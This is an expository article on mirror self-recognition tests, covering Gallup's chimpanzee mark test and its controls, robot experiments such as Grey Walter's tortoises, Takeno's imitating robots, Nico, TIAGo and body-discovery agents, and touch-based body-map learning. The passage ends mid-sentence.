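# Mirror Self-Recognition Tests for Robots and Avatar-Controlling AI Agents, and Whether Passing Shows Self-Representation

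## The mirror test and what changes when a machine takes it

The mirror test, or mark test, is an experiment on self-recognition. A researcher puts a mark on a part of the subject's body that it cannot see directly, such as the forehead, and then lets the subject look in a mirror. The subject passes if it uses the reflection to find the mark on its own body. Psychologists devised the test around 1970 for chimpanzees and human infants, and others have since adapted it for elephants, dolphins, birds and fish. Engineers have given versions of it to robots for decades. Since 2025, researchers have also given it to AI agents that run on language models and control a physical robot or an avatar, which is a figure in a virtual environment.

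Self-recognition means treating a perceived body or image as one's own, as shown by behaviour. Most of the argument about the test concerns what goes on inside the subject, which this definition does not specify.

### Gallup's chimpanzees and Amsterdam's infants

The psychologist Gordon Gallup published the original experiment in *Science* (Gallup 1970, *Chimpanzees*) and gave a fuller account in *Self-Recognition in Primates* (1977). He kept four wild-born, preadolescent chimpanzees one at a time in a small cage in an otherwise empty room, facing a full-length mirror, for 10 days. At first they bobbed, vocalised and made threats, as they would to another chimpanzee. These social responses faded, and after the second or third day the chimpanzees began to use the mirror on themselves: they groomed places they could not otherwise see, picked food from between their teeth, blew bubbles and made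 faces.

Gallup took this as self-recognition, but he expected colleagues to distrust his impressions, so he added a stricter test. After the tenth day he anaesthetised each chimpanzee, removed the mirror, and painted the top of one eyebrow ridge and the upper half of the opposite ear with a bright red dye. He had tried the dye on his own skin to make sure he couldn't smell or feel it. After the chimpanzees recovered, he counted how often they touched the marked places without a mirror, then brought the mirror back and counted again. The touches increased more than 25-fold. The chimpanzees reached for the marked brow over twice as often as for the ear, and some looked at or sniffed the fingers that had touched the dye, although it had long since dried.

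He also marked several chimpanzees that had never seen a mirror. They ignored the dye and behaved as if they had met a stranger, which suggests that the others had learned to recognise themselves during the 10 days. Rhesus, Java and stumptail macaques failed the test. After as many as 21 days with a mirror, they showed no self-directed behaviour and did not reach for their own faces in response to the red marks in the reflection. In his 1970 paper, Gallup called the chimpanzee result "the first experimental demonstration of a self-concept in a subhuman form" (quoted in the Nautilus article *What Do Animals See in a Mirror*). He published little data to support so large a claim. Heyes (1995) pointed out in *Self-recognition in primates* that he gave only totals for the whole group, so a reader cannot tell how large or reliable the effect was in any one of the four animals.

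According to *Self-awareness in human and chimpanzee infants* (Bard, Todd and colleagues, 2006), the developmental psychologist Beulah Amsterdam independently developed a similar test, which she published in 1972. The infant's mother secretly put a spot of rouge beside the child's nose, and the child then faced a mirror. Amsterdam accepted more kinds of response than Gallup did. *Robot in the mirror* (Hoffmann, Wang and colleagues, 2020) lists four: touching the rouge, turning the head to look at the nose, pointing to oneself, and naming oneself. Children can be coached to name themselves, and Bard and colleagues found that a mother's prompting seemed to improve performance, perhaps because it drew out a well-rehearsed answer. Estimates of the age at which children pass differ a little. *Development of visual self-recognition in infancy* (Bahrick, Moss and Fadil, 1996) puts the first attempts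 to wipe off the spot at 15 to 20 months, while Meltzoff (1990) gives 18 to 24.

Children and animals that pass tend to go through similar stages first. CARTA's *Self-Recognition of Mirror Reflection*, a summary by a research centre on human origins, gives the usual order: social behaviour, exploration such as looking behind the mirror, testing movements such as moving the hands while watching the glass, and finally inspection of the subject's own eyes, teeth or hair. The testing movements are especially relevant to machines because a subject that makes them has learned something about the image but has not yet used it to learn about its body. *A comparative study of mirror self-recognition in three corvid species* (Vanhooland, Szabó and colleagues, 2022) describes a scale by the psychologist Philippe Rochat that separates these achievements. On that scale, a child notices that the reflection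 moves when the child does, then connects the reflection with the felt movement, and only after that identifies the reflection as itself.

### What the controls rule out

Chimpanzees touch their faces even without a mirror, so touching a mark on the brow means little unless we know how often they would touch that spot anyway. The no-mirror control measures this by observing the same subject with the same mark but no mirror. If the subject rarely touches the mark in the control, then neither habit nor feeling or smelling the mark explains why it touches the mark more when it has a mirror. Meltzoff describes such touching as rare or absent in Gallup's marked chimpanzees before they had the mirror.

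An animal might touch itself more than it did at baseline without recognising itself. The mirror might excite it and make it touch itself more all over, or, as Heyes suspected, it might have touched itself less during the earlier period without a mirror because the anaesthetic was still wearing off. Heyes therefore asked for counts of touches to matching unmarked places as well. If the mirror reveals the mark, the animal should touch the marked ear more than the unmarked one when the mirror is present, and the gap should shrink or vanish when it is absent. Daniel Povinelli and colleagues ran a comparison of this kind in 1997, and according to *The Mirror Test*, by Gallup, Anderson and Shillito, the chimpanzees touched the marked brow and ear almost exclusively.

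A sham mark controls for the possibility that the handling or the feel of the mark draws attention to the spot. Prior, Schwarz and Güntürkün (2008), in *Mirror-Induced Behavior in the Magpie (Pica pica)*, put marks on the throats of five magpies. Some marks were yellow or red, and others were black and hardly showed against the black feathers. In half of the trials, a non-reflective plate replaced the mirror. Each bird met every combination of mark and surface twice, for eight tests in all. Two of the five, Gerti and Goldie, went for the marked area significantly more often when the mark was coloured and the mirror was present. Touch cannot account for the difference, since a black mark feels the same as a yellow one. The sham was imperfect, because the birds responded to the black mark a few times when the mirror was present, and Prior and colleagues suspected that they could faintly see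 it. A later team tested eight magpies, and none passed.

An animal that recognises itself may still fail the test because it doesn't care about the mark, so failures need their own control. In a 1980 study of rhesus monkeys, Gallup and two colleagues added a second mark that the animal could see directly, and the method soon proved useful with gorillas. In *Self-recognition in chimpanzees and orangutans, but not gorillas*, Suarez and Gallup (1981) found that gorillas seemed unable to learn about themselves from the mirror. According to Anderson and Gallup's *Mirror self-recognition*, the gorillas were keenly interested in the mark on their wrist, but none investigated the one on their brow. Indifference to marks therefore cannot explain why they failed. This control does not show how other animals pass the test.

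These checks do not rule out one alternative explanation. Hoffmann and colleagues note that a subject could take the reflection for another individual with a spot on its face, and then feel its own face to see whether it has one too. That should not count as a pass. Gallup's chimpanzees with no mirror experience provide some evidence against this explanation, since they apparently took the reflection for a marked stranger and did not touch their own brows. However, the group was small, and a more experienced animal might react differently.

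### Three things a pass might show

A shopper looks up at a security screen and sees several people from behind, all in dark coats, one with a price sticker on the shoulder. The shopper leans to one side, and the figure with the sticker leans at the same moment. Noticing this match is an example of contingency tracking, which means registering which perceived changes go with one's own actions, without necessarily storing anything about one's body. The regular link between what an agent does and what it then perceives is called a sensorimotor contingency. The same skill would let the shopper pick out a toy car they were steering by remote control, even though they wouldn't think the car was part of themselves.

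Now the shopper reaches over the shoulder and touches the sticker, without having practised the movement or being able to watch it directly. This draws on a self-model, a stored representation of one's own body that can predict the results of movements not yet made and be corrected when the body changes, for instance when an arm is in plaster.

Self-representation means representing something as oneself, not merely representing a body that happens to be one's own. Someone could know that the third person from the left has a sticker, and even know that person's exact height and reach, without realising "I am the one with the sticker".

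The shopper can match the figure's lean to the lean they feel because of proprioception, the internal sense of the body's position and movement. Proprioception also lets people touch their nose with their eyes shut. In a robot, joint readings provide this information. Psychologists call it kinesthetic-visual matching when a subject recognises that a movement it sees corresponds to one it feels itself making.

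A machine can also compare timing with a prediction. A forward model is a learned predictor of what will be perceived after a given action. People notice theirs when it is wrong, as when they lift a carton they think is full and it flies upward. In an experiment that *BrainCog* (2022) describes, three identical robots waved their arms at once in front of a mirror, and each picked the image whose movements best fitted its own prediction. A forward model may be one component of a self-model, but one that predicts only how one arm looks in one mirror represents very little of a body. A body map represents more, since it records where an agent's body parts are and how touch, vision and joint positions correspond.

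An ordinary mirror test does not separate these routes. Hoffmann and colleagues observe that a subject could reach "it's me in the mirror" by comparing the reflection with a stored image of its own appearance, or by noticing that the reflection moves when it moves. The second way, they note, avoids much of the difficulty of matching pictures. To pick out the mark, the subject would then need only an image of its face, or perhaps just a sense that red spots are unusual. Gallup and colleagues draw the strongest conclusion from a pass, that a subject must already have a sense of self to identify the reflection, while Heyes denies that even well-proven use of a mirror to inspect the body would imply a self-concept. Bahrick and colleagues report that some psychologists think perceiving oneself and having a concept of oneself differ only in degree. The question for any pass, by an animal or a machine,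 is whether it shows contingency tracking, a self-model or self-representation.

### When the subject is a machine

A robot may pass the mirror test because its builder prepared it to. In 1981 the psychologist Robert Epstein and colleagues trained pigeons to peck at marks on their own bodies, and the pigeons then appeared to pass. Gallup and colleagues compared this to teaching people the answers to an IQ test, and noted that the pigeons showed no other sign of recognition, such as preening with the help of the mirror. Later researchers had trouble reproducing even the pecking. Preparing the subject for the test is normal with robots. Hoffmann and colleagues divide the task into recognising oneself, noticing the mark and reaching for it, and they warn that a subject trained with rewards can learn the last step without the other two. They judged most earlier work on robot self-recognition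 to be "largely engineered". An engineered robot that passes still proves that a certain mechanism is sufficient, but its pass is evidence only about the steps that the builder left for it to work out.

A machine also has no itch or curiosity to make it touch a mark. The lack of an itch simplifies the test, since a robot without touch sensors in its face cannot feel a mark at all, whereas Gallup had to find a dye that could not be felt. The lack of curiosity is a more serious problem. Chimpanzees investigate a strange spot and soon lose interest when it turns out not to matter, while the magpies kept at theirs until it came off, perhaps because clean feathers matter so much to a bird. A machine will do neither unless someone gives it a reason, such as a rule to reach towards anything unexpected on the face, or a written instruction. But an instruction to look for a mark reveals that there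 is one. Without any such prompt, a failure may mean only that nothing in the system leads it to touch marks. A directly visible mark helps to check for this, as it did with gorillas, because a robot that ignores paint on its own hand has not been given a fair test. Most machines also lack the social displays that fade in a chimpanzee over several days, so they don't show the surrounding behaviour that the mark test was invented to confirm.

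Learning from text also complicates the test. In a vision-language agent, a model that takes in images and text chooses the actions, and its training data probably includes descriptions of mirrors and of the mirror test itself, including the red dye on the brow. Gallup told Nautilus that his prediction had seemed obvious, since anyone who saw marks on their own face in a mirror would reach up to inspect them. A model can learn this from text as a fact about people and chimpanzees. Gallup could find chimpanzees that had never seen a mirror, but a comparable language model would have to be trained on text with every mention of mirrors removed, which would be expensive and hard to guarantee. Reading alone will not tell an agent which of several figures it is moving or where the mark is on that figure, so passing still requires some perception. But an agent could pass without having discovered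 how mirrors work, so testers have reason to prefer unfamiliar bodies and set-ups that no textbook describes.

Machines are much easier than animals to examine and alter. Hoffmann and colleagues remark that after fifty years of mirror studies, little is known about the mechanisms that let animals pass. With a robot, researchers can open the program, read what it stores, remove a part and run the test again on an otherwise identical copy. In a large neural network they can read every number, though it is difficult to work out what the numbers represent. Testers can also intervene in ways that would be impossible or cruel with a chimpanzee. Delaying the reflection by a second should defeat a system that relies on simultaneous movement, but have less effect on one that uses stored information about its appearance. Lengthening a simulated arm shows whether the system has a stored model of its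 body and can correct it. It is much less obvious what testers would have to change to test for self-representation.

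## Finding what one's own actions move

To track a contingency, an agent needs a record of when it acted, a record of when each thing in view changed, and a way to compare the two. Suppose the shopper at the security screen leans ten times, and the figure with the sticker leans on nine of those occasions. The shopper then stands still for ten equally long moments, and the figure leans once. The figure's chance of moving is 0.9 when the shopper acts and 0.1 otherwise. For a stranger in the same picture, the chance might be 0.3 in both cases. In general, a thing is contingent on an agent's actions if

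P(change | action) ≠ P(change | no action),

and an agent tracks the contingency if it treats the thing differently because of that difference. Both probabilities matter. A ceiling fan also moves every time the shopper leans, and only its movement at other times shows that the shopper isn't driving it.

In this way, an agent may pick out a limb, a shadow, a reflection or a machine across the room. But the definition requires a comparison, and the first robot to behave oddly in front of a mirror did not make one.

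### Grey Walter's tortoises

By the end of 1949 the neurophysiologist William Grey Walter had built two small wheeled robots, Elmer and Elsie, at his house in Bristol, which he called tortoises. Each had a photocell, a contact that closed when something pushed the shell, a driving motor, a steering motor, and a control circuit with two vacuum tubes. In the dark, the steering motor kept turning the front wheel and the photocell together, so the robot moved in loops while it scanned the room. When a moderate light reached the photocell, a relay cut off the steering motor, and the robot drove towards the light.

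Walter had also fitted a small lamp to the front of the robot to show him when the steering motor was running. The lamp had an effect he had not planned when the robot faced a mirror. The photocell turned towards the lamp's reflection, and the relay cut off the steering motor and the lamp, which shared a circuit. The reflection vanished, the relay released, and the lamp came back on. As this cycle repeated, the robot flickered and jigged in front of the glass. Walter wrote in *Scientific American* in 1950 that if an animal behaved like this, biologists could fairly credit it with "a capacity for self-recognition".

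The circuit fully explains the dance without any recognition. The tortoise kept no record of when its lamp was on and made no comparisons. It reacted to light, and in front of a mirror its reaction changed the light it received. A public-address system also reacts in a special way to its own output, howling when its microphone picks up its loudspeaker, without recognising itself.

The reaction did not require a mirror. Walter reported that a white surface could also trigger it by reflecting enough of the lamp's light. Two tortoises that met face to face showed a related pattern. Each robot's lamp went out whenever the other's came into view, so both lamps flickered for a while before the robots backed away from each other. Walter regarded this as a distinct kind of behaviour, but the same relay produced it.

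The historical evidence for the dance is also weaker than its fame suggests. In *The first biologically inspired robots* (2003), Owen Holland examined the well-known photograph of Elsie at a mirror. Walter had mounted a candle on the robot so that a long exposure would trace its path. The candle was much brighter than the robot's lamp and stayed alight whatever the robot did. Holland thinks the regular zigzag in the picture probably shows Elsie approaching the reflected candle, bumping into the glass and backing off. According to *Self-recognition and the Mirror Dance*, a page on a cybernetics history website, people at a Bristol laboratory with replica tortoises said in 2009 that they had not managed to reproduce the behaviour satisfactorily.

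A typescript probably written by Walter, which Holland found in the archive of Walter's institute, suggests that an agent may recognise itself by perceiving the effect it has on its surroundings. Walter's robot tortoise affected its surroundings but had no means of registering that the effect was its own.

### Takeno's imitating robots

Junichi Takeno, a roboticist at Meiji University in Japan, gave his robots a way to do this. *A Robot Succeeds in 100% Mirror Image Cognition* (Takeno, 2008) describes experiments with Khepera robots, small wheeled machines that sense one another by infrared light. Three small neural networks made each robot copy the movements of whatever stood in front of it. The program then calculated a coincidence rate, the share of the time the robot's behaviour matched its partner's.

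Takeno measured how often the robot's behaviour matched that of three partners. This coincidence rate was about 70% with the robot's own mirror image, about 60% with a second robot that it controlled through cables, and about 50% with an independent robot that ran the same imitation program. Takeno regarded the cable-controlled robot as part of the first robot's body, so 60% became the threshold for "self". The "100%" in the title means that the mirror image always scored higher than the cable-controlled robot. Conscious Robots' *Can a robot pass the mirror test?*, a web article on an earlier version of the work, misreports the 70% as the accuracy with which the robots passed the test.

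There are several reasons to doubt that the score detects a self. The threshold was derived from the same experiments it was then used to classify. A robot that copies its partner will agree with it even when the partner leads, so a high rate of agreement does not show which of the two is responsible for the movement. A mirror image also has an advantage over a second robot that is unrelated to whose image it is. A reflection has no motors to slip or lag, whereas a second robot has friction, slightly different sensors and a program to run.

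In a later experiment, reported in *Research and Development of Conscious Robot* (2010), Komatsu and Takeno repeated the comparison with another make of robot, the e-puck, and a more elaborate program. The mirror image now scored about 95%, the cable-controlled robot 76% and the independent robot 49%. When they added a delay to the signals in the cable, the controlled robot's rate fell to 36%, below that of the independent robot, although the first robot still commanded its every movement. Komatsu and Takeno drew no firm conclusion from this, but it shows that the coincidence rate depends on how quickly and faithfully the other robot copies the first, and that control alone does not ensure a high score.

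Takeno came close to conceding this. Asked whether the robot can tell itself from any other robot, he answered that it cannot, because it would count a partner with better sensors and motors than its own as part of itself. He added that no robot could outperform a mirror image. That is true, but the robot prefers the mirror image only because the image is the best imitator.

### Nico's window and its three explanations

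Brian Scassellati's group at Yale University worked with Nico, a humanoid torso with the proportions of a one-year-old child. Philipp Michel, Kevin Gold and Scassellati published Nico's first method in 2004. The robot moved its arm, measured how long movement took to appear in the camera image, and learned a typical time window. It then labelled as its own anything that began to move within that window after a motor command. The weakness of this method is that a person who happens to reach for a cup within the window is also labelled as the robot's own.

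The robot Nico is a good example of nearly pure contingency tracking. In *A Bayesian Robot That Distinguishes "Self" from "Other"*, Gold and Scassellati (2007) had Nico evaluate three explanations for every moving region in its view. They published a fuller journal account in 2009.

Nico models an inanimate object as a region that moves with the same small probability at each moment. It models itself as a region that moves with one probability while Nico's motors are running and another while they are at rest. Its model of another agent uses the same two probabilities, but they depend on that agent's motors, which Nico cannot observe. Nico therefore keeps a running estimate of whether the other agent is acting or resting and averages over the two possibilities.

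Nico learned the probabilities by watching its own arm for four minutes without a mirror. The arm made a sweep of about a second roughly every five seconds. All three probabilities started at 0.5, as if movement had nothing to do with the motors. They settled near 0.73 for movement while the motors ran, 0.11 for movement while the motors were off, and 0.02 for random movement of inanimate things. The difference between the first two values is the contingency between the motors and movement. Nico learned all three values despite many tracking errors and students walking past in the corridor.

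Bayes' rule updates the probability of each explanation by multiplying its prior probability by the probability of the observations if that explanation were true, then rescaling the results so that they add up to 1. The following example uses Nico's priors and movement probabilities, but with invented observations and an invented 10% chance that another agent switches between acting and resting at each step.

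Gold and Scassellati set the priors at 0.8 for an inanimate object and 0.1 each for self and other. When Nico's motors run and a region moves, each prior is multiplied by the probability of that movement under its hypothesis. For "self", the product is 0.1 × 0.73 = 0.073. For "inanimate", it is 0.8 × 0.02 = 0.016. For "other", Nico begins with an even chance that the agent is acting, so the probability of movement is the average of 0.73 and 0.11, or 0.42, and the product is 0.1 × 0.42 = 0.042. Dividing each product by their sum, 0.131, gives 0.56 for self, 0.12 for inanimate and 0.32 for other. Next, Nico's motors stop, and the region either stops too or keeps moving.

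| Explanation | Prior | Motors run, region moves | Then motors rest, region still | Or motors rest, region moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self | 0.10 | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.24 |
| Other agent | 0.10 | 0.32 | 0.17 | 0.75 |
| Inanimate | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.01 |

If something moves once when the robot moves, "self" becomes the leading explanation, but a single movement at the wrong time overturns it. The method therefore handles a person who moves at the same time as the robot better than a time window does, because the person will eventually move while the robot is resting or stay still while it moves.

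For the test, Gold and Scassellati froze the learned values and placed Nico in front of a mirror. Nico classified the reflected arm as "self" after one complete movement and continued to do so. It then faced Gold for two minutes, while he sat still, drank water or juggled, and classified him as another agent. They repeated the procedure 20 times, with Nico learning from scratch each time, and it classified both its reflection and Gold correctly in every trial.

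Gallup's chimpanzees took days to stop treating the reflection as a stranger, but Nico needed no practice with mirrors because it had learned so little. Its two probabilities describe when movement occurs but not where, so an arm that appears in an unexpected place, facing the wrong way, fits them as well as the real one does. Gold and Scassellati suggest that animals may be slower because they use richer models, which take longer to learn and lead the animals to form expectations about location that a mirror violates.

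Nico's "self model" consists of two probabilities, which fall well short of a stored model of its body. Shortening Nico's forearm by a few centimetres would hardly have changed them. Because movement was coded only as on or off, anyone who started and stopped in time with the arm would also count as Nico, however differently they moved. In Yale Alumni Magazine's *I, robot*, Scassellati called the method "this dumb simple algorithm".

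The simplicity of Nico's method supports Gold and Scassellati's argument. Gallup had linked mirror self-recognition to social understanding, the ability to grasp how one appears to others. Nico classified its reflection without any such understanding, by something close to kinesthetic-visual matching. Gold and Scassellati acknowledge that this was not a full mirror test, because Nico had no mark to find, did not reach for its face, and put its arm and the arm's reflection in the same category without distinguishing them. They add that these missing parts do not seem terribly difficult, given what Epstein's pigeons learned with training. But finding a mark requires linking the image to a place on the body, and Nico's two probabilities contain no information about location.

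### Sharper signatures: delay and shape

Other engineers made it harder for a robot to mistake other things for itself. Stoytchev (2011), in *Self-detection in robots*, used the delay between a motor command and the movement that the robot then sees. The robot first makes random rhythmic movements, called motor babbling by analogy with infants, and estimates its delay from what it observes. It then classifies whatever moves after that delay as "self" and everything else as "other". Someone who copies the robot by watching it will usually react too late to be classified as "self".

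This makes the robot harder to imitate but more dependent on its surroundings. If a researcher replaced the mirror with a video screen that ran a second late, the robot would class its own image as "other" until it learned the new delay. The same thing happened with Takeno's cable-controlled robot, which was fully controlled but scored like a stranger because its signals lagged.

In the experiment by Yi Zeng and colleagues, three identical robots waved their arms in front of one mirror at the same time, so Nico's on/off record would have been of little use to them. Each robot had to predict the shape of its movement as well as the timing. Two robots that happened to make the same gesture together would still have been indistinguishable.

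### Random actions as an experiment

Timing can also mislead an agent that moves at regular intervals. Nico moved roughly every five seconds, so it might have mistaken a light that blinked every five seconds for part of itself. An agent can reduce this risk by acting at random times, which nothing else in the room could match except by chance. *Body Discovery of Embodied AI* (Sun, Tian and colleagues, 2025) bases its method on this principle, which it borrows from clinical trials. The agent treats each moment as a patient and its own action as a drug given to some patients at random.

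The agent starts with a set of control signals and no information about what they do. It can observe features of every object in a simulated scene, such as position, rotation or whether a lamp is on. At each stage it either sends one of the signals or sends none, in a random order. For each signal, object and feature, it then calculates a difference in means:

effect = average change when the signal was sent − average change when no signal was sent.

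If a drone rises by 2 metres on average after signal 3 and by 0.1 metres when the agent does nothing, the estimated effect of signal 3 is a rise of 1.9 metres. This extends the comparison of two probabilities at the start of the section from whether something moved to how far it moved. The agent also learns what each signal does, which it would not learn from only classifying the drone as "self".

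A difference in means can arise by chance, so the agent needs to know how large a chance difference might be. Sun and colleagues use a permutation test, which the statistician Ronald Fisher devised. The test assumes that the signal does nothing to the object. If so, the recorded changes would have been the same whenever the agent had acted, so the agent can shuffle the labels "signal" and "no signal" among the stages without altering anything else. It shuffles them many times and recalculates the difference each time. The p-value is the share of shuffles that give a difference at least as large as the real one, in either direction. If the p-value is small enough, the agent adds the object to its list of body parts.

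Suppose an object moves by the same amount every time the agent acts and never otherwise, and the agent has acted in 4 stages and rested in 4. There are 70 ways to choose which 4 of the 8 stages are labelled "action". Only the true labelling and its exact opposite give a difference in movement between action and rest as large as the observed one, so the smallest possible p-value is 2/70, or about 0.029. Eight stages can therefore be enough to meet the usual threshold of 0.05.

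But an agent that tests ten objects at this threshold has ten chances of a false positive. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, here giving 0.005, and the object now fails even with perfect results. Five stages of each kind give 2/252, or 0.008, which is still too high. Six of each give 924 labellings, and 2/924 is about 0.002, which passes. More objects, features or signals mean more tests, so an agent with a complicated body in a crowded room has to experiment for much longer. In the most complex scene that Sun and colleagues analysed, results kept improving up to about 310 stages before levelling off.

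Random timing helps the method distinguish an agent's own effects from those of other agents. When Sun and colleagues let other agents move objects more vigorously, the method's performance did not obviously fall. Failed actions, environmental disturbances and sensor errors did more harm. The method also assumes that a signal takes effect only in the stage in which the agent sends it. An arm that moves one stage late would break that assumption, and the agent would attribute the movement to the wrong action. Stoytchev's robot avoids this mistake by learning its delay first.

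Sun and colleagues present four of the simulated scenes, which contained a mirror, as a version of Gallup's test. The mirror stood at a random place and angle, and the simulator copied everything in front of the mirror into a "mirror world" as additional objects. The agent had to list all the objects it controlled. Its score was F1, which combines recall (the share of the correct objects that it listed) with precision (the share of its listed objects that were correct). F1 reaches 1 only if both are perfect. The table gives the scores with the Bonferroni correction, next to those for the same kinds of body without a mirror.

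| Body to find | F1 without mirror | F1 with mirror |
|---|---|---|
| Robotic arm | 0.779 | 0.805 |
| Group of robotic dogs | 0.913 | 0.907 |
| Group of drones | 0.981 | 0.956 |
| Group of lights | 0.996 | 0.992 |

These high scores come from a rule that counted reflections as correct answers, so an agent that listed a dog and its reflection got credit for both. Sun and colleagues therefore never tested whether the method could tell a body from its reflection, rather than treating the reflection as a second set of limbs. A reflected light goes on and off exactly when the real one does, so the permutation test has to treat them alike. A reflected dog gives slightly more information, because it moves the opposite way when the real dog walks towards the glass, but this shows only that the two are mirror images of each other. To find out which one is real, the agent would need another fact, such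 as that only one of them can knock over a chair.

Another problem is that for the dogs, drones and lights, recall and precision before correction are each the same in the mirror and no-mirror tasks to three decimal places. For the dogs, they remain the same after correction. Randomly generated scenes would be very unlikely to produce such a match, and Sun and colleagues do not explain it. Until someone reruns these three tasks, their mirror scores deserve little weight.

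Sun and colleagues define a body by its function, as whatever carries out the agent's commands, so a scattered group of lamps qualifies. This very broad definition is reasonable for an AI system that has to take over the devices in an unfamiliar house. It also makes the remote-controlled toy car part of the shopper's body for as long as the shopper holds the controller.

### Predicting where the hand will appear

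Lanillos, Pages and Cheng (2020), in *Robot self/other distinction*, extended tracking by having a robot learn what it should see. The robot, TIAGo, has wheels, a head camera and an arm with seven joints. Before it faced a mirror, TIAGo learned which directions of movement in the camera image go with leftward and rightward movements of its hand. It could then estimate the probability that any new movement in view was contingent on its own.

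In front of the mirror, TIAGo waved its hand left and right with random pauses of up to three seconds. At first its predictions of where the reflected hand would appear were far off, but because the movement was contingent, the robot began collecting examples that paired its seven joint angles with the position of the moving patch in the image. After 200 examples or 20 seconds, it stopped and trained a small neural network on them. The network is a forward model, which uses joint angles to predict where the hand will appear and estimates how uncertain that prediction is.

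The robot then kept waving and compared each prediction with the camera image. Along one direction of the image, if the prediction misses by e and the model expects a typical error of σ, the evidence for "I produced this" is the log-likelihood

−½ (e²/σ² + ln σ² + ln 2π),

to which the robot adds the logarithm of the probability that the movement was contingent. Suppose that σ is 10 pixels. A miss of 5 pixels gives e²/σ² = 0.25, and a miss of 50 pixels gives 25. The difference in log-likelihood is about 12.4, so the forward model makes the small miss roughly 240,000 times as likely as the large one. These pixel values are invented, but they show why a wrong movement costs so much. The robot sums and smooths this evidence over time, so one bad frame lowers the probability of "self" without settling the matter.

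Lanillos and colleagues placed TIAGo at 10 random positions in front of the mirror and ran 10 trials at each. The robot classified the image as itself every time. They ran the same number of trials with two similar robots facing each other and making the same movements with different random pauses. TIAGo found nothing contingent to learn from, so its predictions stayed poor and it classified the other robot as not itself. It also rejected a human experimenter who tried to copy its movements, because the copying had small delays and differences. In these trials, the robot sometimes drifted into following the other's hand, which looked like imitation. This was an unplanned side effect of its ability to move its arm to reduce prediction error.

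Lanillos and colleagues acknowledge that a partner moving in perfect synchrony would still fool TIAGo. They point out that people also feel in control of an arm that moves in step with their commands at every instant. However, TIAGo is harder to fool than Nico. A person could pass as Nico by starting and stopping at the right times, but to pass as TIAGo they would also have to put their hand in the predicted place.

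It is debatable whether this is still mere tracking. Unlike Nico, TIAGo stores a mapping that covers arm positions it has never tried, and it retrains the mapping when errors become large. A self-model must provide prediction and correction, among other things. But the mapping describes a spot in a picture, so if someone moved the mirror half a metre to the left, the predictions would fail and the robot would have to learn again, although its body had not changed. A model of the body should keep working when the mirror moves and fail when the arm changes. TIAGo's model would also be much the same if a second arm, wired to the same commands, stood where the reflection appears. TIAGo's method is best described as contingency tracking with an added forward model of one image.

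Lanillos and colleagues argue that a robot can pass part of the mirror test without being self-conscious, and they say their robot, TIAGo, could not pass the original test. TIAGo could predict where its reflected hand would appear on the way to its forehead, but it lacked the body map it would need to locate its forehead.

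## Learning a body map from touch and vision

A body map holds the information a robot needs to reach parts of its own body, such as where its forehead is and which joint angles would bring its hand there. Engineers usually write the map themselves, but a robot can learn much of it by touching its own body.

### Why self-touch is special

If you lay your right hand on your left forearm, both the hand and the forearm feel the contact. Roboticists call this pair of signals a double touch. If you lay the same hand on a table, only the hand feels contact, and if someone else touches your forearm, only the forearm does. A robot with touch-sensitive skin can therefore infer that it is probably touching itself when two patches of its skin register contact at the same moment.

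The rule can fail because a robot that holds a box between its hands also gets two touch signals, although its hands never meet. Joint readings help detect the mistake, because two patches of skin can meet only in certain postures, while boxes of different widths produce two signals in many others.

A double touch also shows that two points on the skin are in the same place, and the joint readings record the posture that brought them together. A robot can work out the layout of its body from enough of these touches and joint readings.

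*Differential Rooting Response by Neonates* (Rochat and Hespos, 1997) studied the rooting reflex, in which a baby turns its head towards a touch on the cheek and opens its mouth. The study compared how five newborns and eleven four-week-old infants responded when their own hand touched their cheek and when an experimenter's finger did. The newborns rooted more in response to the finger. Rochat and Hespos proposed that infants have a sense of themselves as distinct from their surroundings from birth, long before they recognise themselves in mirrors. A simpler mechanism could produce the same result, such as a reflex that weakens whenever the hand and cheek are touched at the same time.

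The direction of the difference is also uncertain. In *The Emergence of Self‐Awareness in Preterm Infants*, an examiner either guided the baby's own hand to the area around its mouth or touched the area directly. This time, 18 of 27 infants responded more to their own hand. If each infant were equally likely to respond more to either touch, a split at least this uneven would occur about one time in eight. Even if infants can tell the two touches apart, this may involve only knowledge of the body's layout and possible actions. In *The role of self-touch experience in the formation of the self*, Hoffmann (2017) calls this knowledge the sensorimotor self, which comes before reflection and language.

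### Linking touch to sight

Minoru Asada's group at Osaka University wanted robots to learn their body maps from raw sensations. In 2003, Yoshikawa, Hosoda and Asada proposed looking for signals that stay constant across the senses. Whenever a robot returns its head and arm to the same posture, its arm appears at the same place and distance in the camera image, whereas a chair or a person in the background may have moved. Anything in view that hardly varies for a given posture is therefore probably part of the body. This method works only if the surroundings change, because the wall opposite a bolted-down robot looks as constant as the robot's arm. The robot would also mistake its arm's reflection for part of its body until someone moved the mirror.

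In 2004, Yoshikawa, Hosoda and Asada, in *Binding tactile and visual sensations via unique association by cross-anchoring*, added touch. When the robot's hand touches its trunk, the hand hides that spot from the camera. A robot that pairs each double touch with the part of the trunk that disappears from view could learn where it feels each part and where it sees it. However, the arm also hides other parts of the trunk, so one touch goes with several disappearances. A trunk with only three places shows the problem:

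| Place the hand touches | Places hidden from the camera |
|---|---|
| Left | Left |
| Middle | Left, middle |
| Right | Left, middle, right |

A touch on the left hides only the left place, so those two must match. The right place disappears only during a touch on the right, so they must match too, which leaves the middle touch for the middle place. Counting which events occur together cannot show which touch belongs to the left place, because that place disappears during all three touches.

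The robot does not reason in this way, but its learning rule has the same effect. Every touch has a link to every place on the trunk, with a strength *w*. When a touch and a disappearance occur together, the link between them moves a tenth of the way towards a target value:

new *w* = *w* + 0.1 × (e^(−T) × e^(−V) − *w*)

Here T is the total strength of the touch's links to other places, and V is the total strength of the hidden place's links to other touches. The target is 1 if neither has any rival links, and falls to about 0.14 if each has rival links that add up to 1. Each time a link grows, the rule also weakens its rivals. Unambiguous pairs therefore become linked early, which makes their neighbours less ambiguous.

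Yoshikawa and colleagues tested the rule in a simulation with ten places, a sliding arm and a rotating camera. After 4,000 double touches, the robot had matched every touch to the correct place, and the links had formed from both ends of the trunk towards the centre. The rule also worked when the robot distinguished twice as many touch positions as visual ones. The learned links let the robot turn its camera towards whatever part of its trunk it was touching. However, the program could already detect double touches and hidden places, and the researchers had divided the postures into suitable groups in advance. They also had to choose the strength of the competition between links carefully.

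### Parts the robot cannot see

A robot cannot use this method for its face, because its cameras are in its head and never see the face directly. Fuke, Ogino and Asada (2007), in *Invisible facial parts detection in the tactile body image*, had a robot keep track of its hand after the hand had left the camera's view. While the hand is visible, the robot learns how small changes in its joint angles move the hand across the image. A table of these rates is called a Jacobian:

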